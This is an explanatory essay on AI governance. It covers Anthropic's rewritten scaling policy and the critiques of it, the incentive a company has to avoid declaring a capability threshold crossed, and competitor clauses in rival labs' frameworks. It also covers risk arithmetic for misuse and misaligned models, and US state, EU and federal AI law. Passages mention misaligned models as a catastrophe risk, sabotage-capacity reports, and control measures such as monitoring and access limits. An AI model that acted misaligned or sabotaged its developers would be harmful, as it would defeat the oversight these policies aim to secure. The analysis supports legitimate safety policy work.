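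Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, led the rewrite and strongly defends it. Karnofsky considers the 2023 policy a first attempt that others wrongly came to treat as sacred. He argues that AI changes so quickly that a company can easily promise the wrong thing, and a rigid promise then pulls staff away from more useful safety work.

The ASL-3 goals worked because they were difficult but possible, and they got many teams to cooperate on protections against biological misuse. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to reach the next levels within a couple of years without stopping or nearly stopping development. Staff lost their sense of urgency because those later goals seemed out of reach. This resembles Barro and Gordon's result that a central bank can achieve more with a weaker promise than with a perfect one that nobody expects it to keep.

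Karnofsky also doubts that the two-company example describes AI. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so they may prefer racing to a joint pause. If the evidence of danger is still ambiguous, a company that paused alone might look alarmist and make later warnings less believable. Karnofsky can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be right, but does not think anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise a pause.

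### Two outside views

GovAI first reacted rather negatively and then became more positive. It compares three options for Anthropic. Keeping the promise and pausing would have put the company behind its rivals. Keeping the promise and using the escape clause would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk. GovAI considers the third option best, which is to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

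GovAI still thinks the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a strong public signal, while a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the same transparency. It argues that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

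Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that announcing the change early was more honest than breaking the promise later. But people had relied on the promise when they decided whether to work for Anthropic or support it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but should still be held accountable.

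Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger now says this meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines could not move. Habryka objects that a company that can change its commitment at any time has not committed to pausing.

Mowshowitz's most important objection is that Anthropic's policy now allows it to be the first developer to cross a threshold, even if this adds a lot of risk. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could relax its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz expects the change to make other companies less willing to hold back, and concludes that the policy now contains only statements of intent.

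Mowshowitz also promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. The pauses of November 2026 are a partial test. None of Anthropic's published promises clearly required them, so a company can show restraint without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose how long to wait, and the training delay may barely slow progress, so the pauses don't resolve Mowshowitz's doubts about a long pause that requires significant sacrifice.

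### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger burdensome requirements, as the company itself argued. Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company's judgments were unreasonable.

Suppose declaring costs the company *D*, failing to declare costs it *R* if outsiders find out, and the chance that they find out is *d*. A company that considers only its own interest declares when:

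*D* < *d* × *R*

If *R* is 100, *d* is 30 percent and *D* is 50, the company stays silent, because *D* is greater than *d* × *R*, which is 30. It will declare if a milder response brings *D* down to 10, or if better outside checks raise *d* to 60 percent while *D* stays at 50. These incentives matter even if nobody lies, because when the evidence is ambiguous, people can sincerely prefer the reading that lets them carry on.

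Anthropic mostly chose to lower *D*. Critics object that this also weakens the protection the declaration was supposed to provide. Raising *d* keeps that protection but requires evaluators with good access and the freedom to publish.

The timing of two decisions fits the claim about incentives. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out and depended on subjective judgments. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. In November, with no general promise to pause in place, the company declared it had met the remaining one.

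However, the evidence has other explanations. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal by November. Crossing the lower threshold would also have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that the model's misalignment risks were under control, which is much less of a burden than a pause. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's capacity for sabotage anyway.

The November declaration could also make one of the competitor clauses relevant. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold. Once Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, it must delay as needed if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models, so this evidence may never exist. If the clause instead required Anthropic to delay unless it had evidence of a competitor close behind,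 Anthropic would have to delay when it didn't know how close its competitors were.

### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that its research threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, since readers could have taken "doubling" to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. Cotra's estimate shows how much the two can differ.

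Version 3.1 also stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. By July, the policy stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. This wording allows restraint like November's but does not require it.

Version 3.2 gave the independent trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports, but lets the company limit access to the full report to 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if a public report hides too much, so the limit weakens one internal check, though it also makes leaks less likely.

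Anthropic has met some of the new goals. In October, nearly three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the goal was to match or beat what all the participants in its public reward program could find together. Anthropic had been only moderately confident of succeeding, so the goal was difficult but within reach.

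The roadmap now also covers the pace of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

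Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is less specific. It recommends protections for the industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is closest to what the economists recommend, because it names an event that outsiders can partly observe and exposes the company to bad publicity if it uses the clause. Google DeepMind's sets no such conditions, so it would be hard to tell whether the company had broken its commitment. Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's current clauses mostly describe when the company will do more rather than less.

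OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than its rival, but if several companies each promise only to be a little better than the least careful one, that company sets the standard for all of them. An escape clause could prevent this by specifying minimum safeguards that always apply.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Whether a promise is worth keeping when rivals do not keep it depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger is misuse, attackers need only one model with weak safeguards. Suppose three companies reach a dangerous ability at three-month intervals. If only the first refuses to release it, attackers wait three more months for the second company's model. In the slow misuse world, defenders may be able to use that time well, and the first company can release its model once its safeguards are ready. In the fast misuse world, the delay may shrink to weeks.

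Misalignment is different because each company's model is a separate danger. If each of three companies in the slow misalignment world has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 27 percent, and it falls to 19 percent if one company stops. Restraint therefore helps even if the others continue. But if losing the safety research of the company that stopped raised the risk from each of the others above about 14.6 percent, the total would exceed 27 percent.

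In the fast misalignment world, the leader might carry a 20 percent risk and two followers 2 percent each, for a total of about 23 percent. If the leader stops and the followers' risks stay the same, the total falls to 4 percent. If one follower then takes the leader's place and its 20 percent risk, the total rises to nearly 22 percent. The leader's restraint therefore removes most of the risk, but only while no follower replaces the leader.

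In June, Anthropic repeated its warning about slowing down alone, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The same concern applies to countries. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* expects that a long, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would significantly reduce risk. It expects more ambiguous effects from a pause on large training runs only in the West, with no limit on new hardware, partly because companies could keep collecting chips and jump ahead when the pause ended.

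### Splitting the promise in two

These differences suggest that a company should promise unconditionally to monitor its own models, limit their access to important systems and test them before internal use, because these measures reduce the danger from that company whatever its rivals do. It should also promise unconditionally to use filters against biological misuse, because Anthropic has already shown that it can afford them.

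A long halt or a large cut in research fits better in a reciprocal promise, because its benefit and the temptation to break the promise both depend more on what rivals do.

Anthropic made roughly this split in version 3.0, but GovAI thinks it could have made more of its commitments unconditional. For example, Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Rivals would gain little from either promise, so Anthropic would have little reason to break it.

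The reciprocal part of the commitment needs a realistic standard of proof. Anthropic will match its competitors' protections only when it has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single secretive company can keep the promise from taking effect. A promise between two or three named companies, with agreed inspections, would be easier to trigger. Other developers could still catch up, so the promise would also need an end date or a clause covering new competitors.

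### Inspections and penalties

In the two-company example, inspections work by raising *b*, each company's confidence that the other will pause. With a penalty of 2.5 points, raising that confidence from 40 to 60 percent makes pausing the better choice. Anthropic's yearly outside review can't give its rivals that confidence, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. Evaluators working inside several companies could provide it. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has called for similar steps across the industry.

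A financial penalty raises *F*, what a developer loses by breaking a promise. But a fine for failing to pause also gives the developer a reason to hide that the trigger has gone off. The fine for hiding a crossed threshold therefore has to be larger than the fine for crossing it openly and responding late. If the developer pays a deposit in advance, as in Mengesha's proposed registry of crisis plans, nobody needs to collect the money later.

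Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks can also lead them to promise less, because a vague framework is the safest legally. A law can prevent this only by setting a minimum for what the framework must achieve.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act turn parts of the voluntary system into law, and the EU's AI Act goes further:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
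|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| **Can officials block a model under this law?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
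| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |

SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and they may not make false or misleading statements about how well they follow their frameworks. This gives a company a legal reason to be honest about a crossed threshold. However, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore requires a company to follow its framework while it is in force, but doesn't stop the company from replacing it with a weaker one.

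The fine is also small relative to revenue, since even a company that barely meets the revenue cutoff takes in more than $1 million a day. If a pause would delay sales for weeks, a fine of this size will not change the developer's decision, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The New York law also adds an office to oversee developers.

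The EU's rules come closest to a binding promise to pause. A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They define "acceptable" themselves, but the European Commission can investigate, restrict a model's sale and impose fines, which could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

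Legal duties may not cover a company's strongest public promises. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for meeting its legal obligations. Anthropic can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators use. The separation also lets it make ambitious voluntary promises that are not legally binding.

### The federal bills

The United States had no comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

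| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

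A rule that binds every US developer would solve much of the problem Anthropic cited for dropping its promise to pause, though it would not bind developers in China. Approval before release mainly protects against misuse by the public. The SAFE AI Act would do more about misaligned models inside companies, because its evaluators would already be there. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. That may be early enough in a slow takeoff, but it would be too late if Kokotajlo is right to expect superintelligence in 2027.
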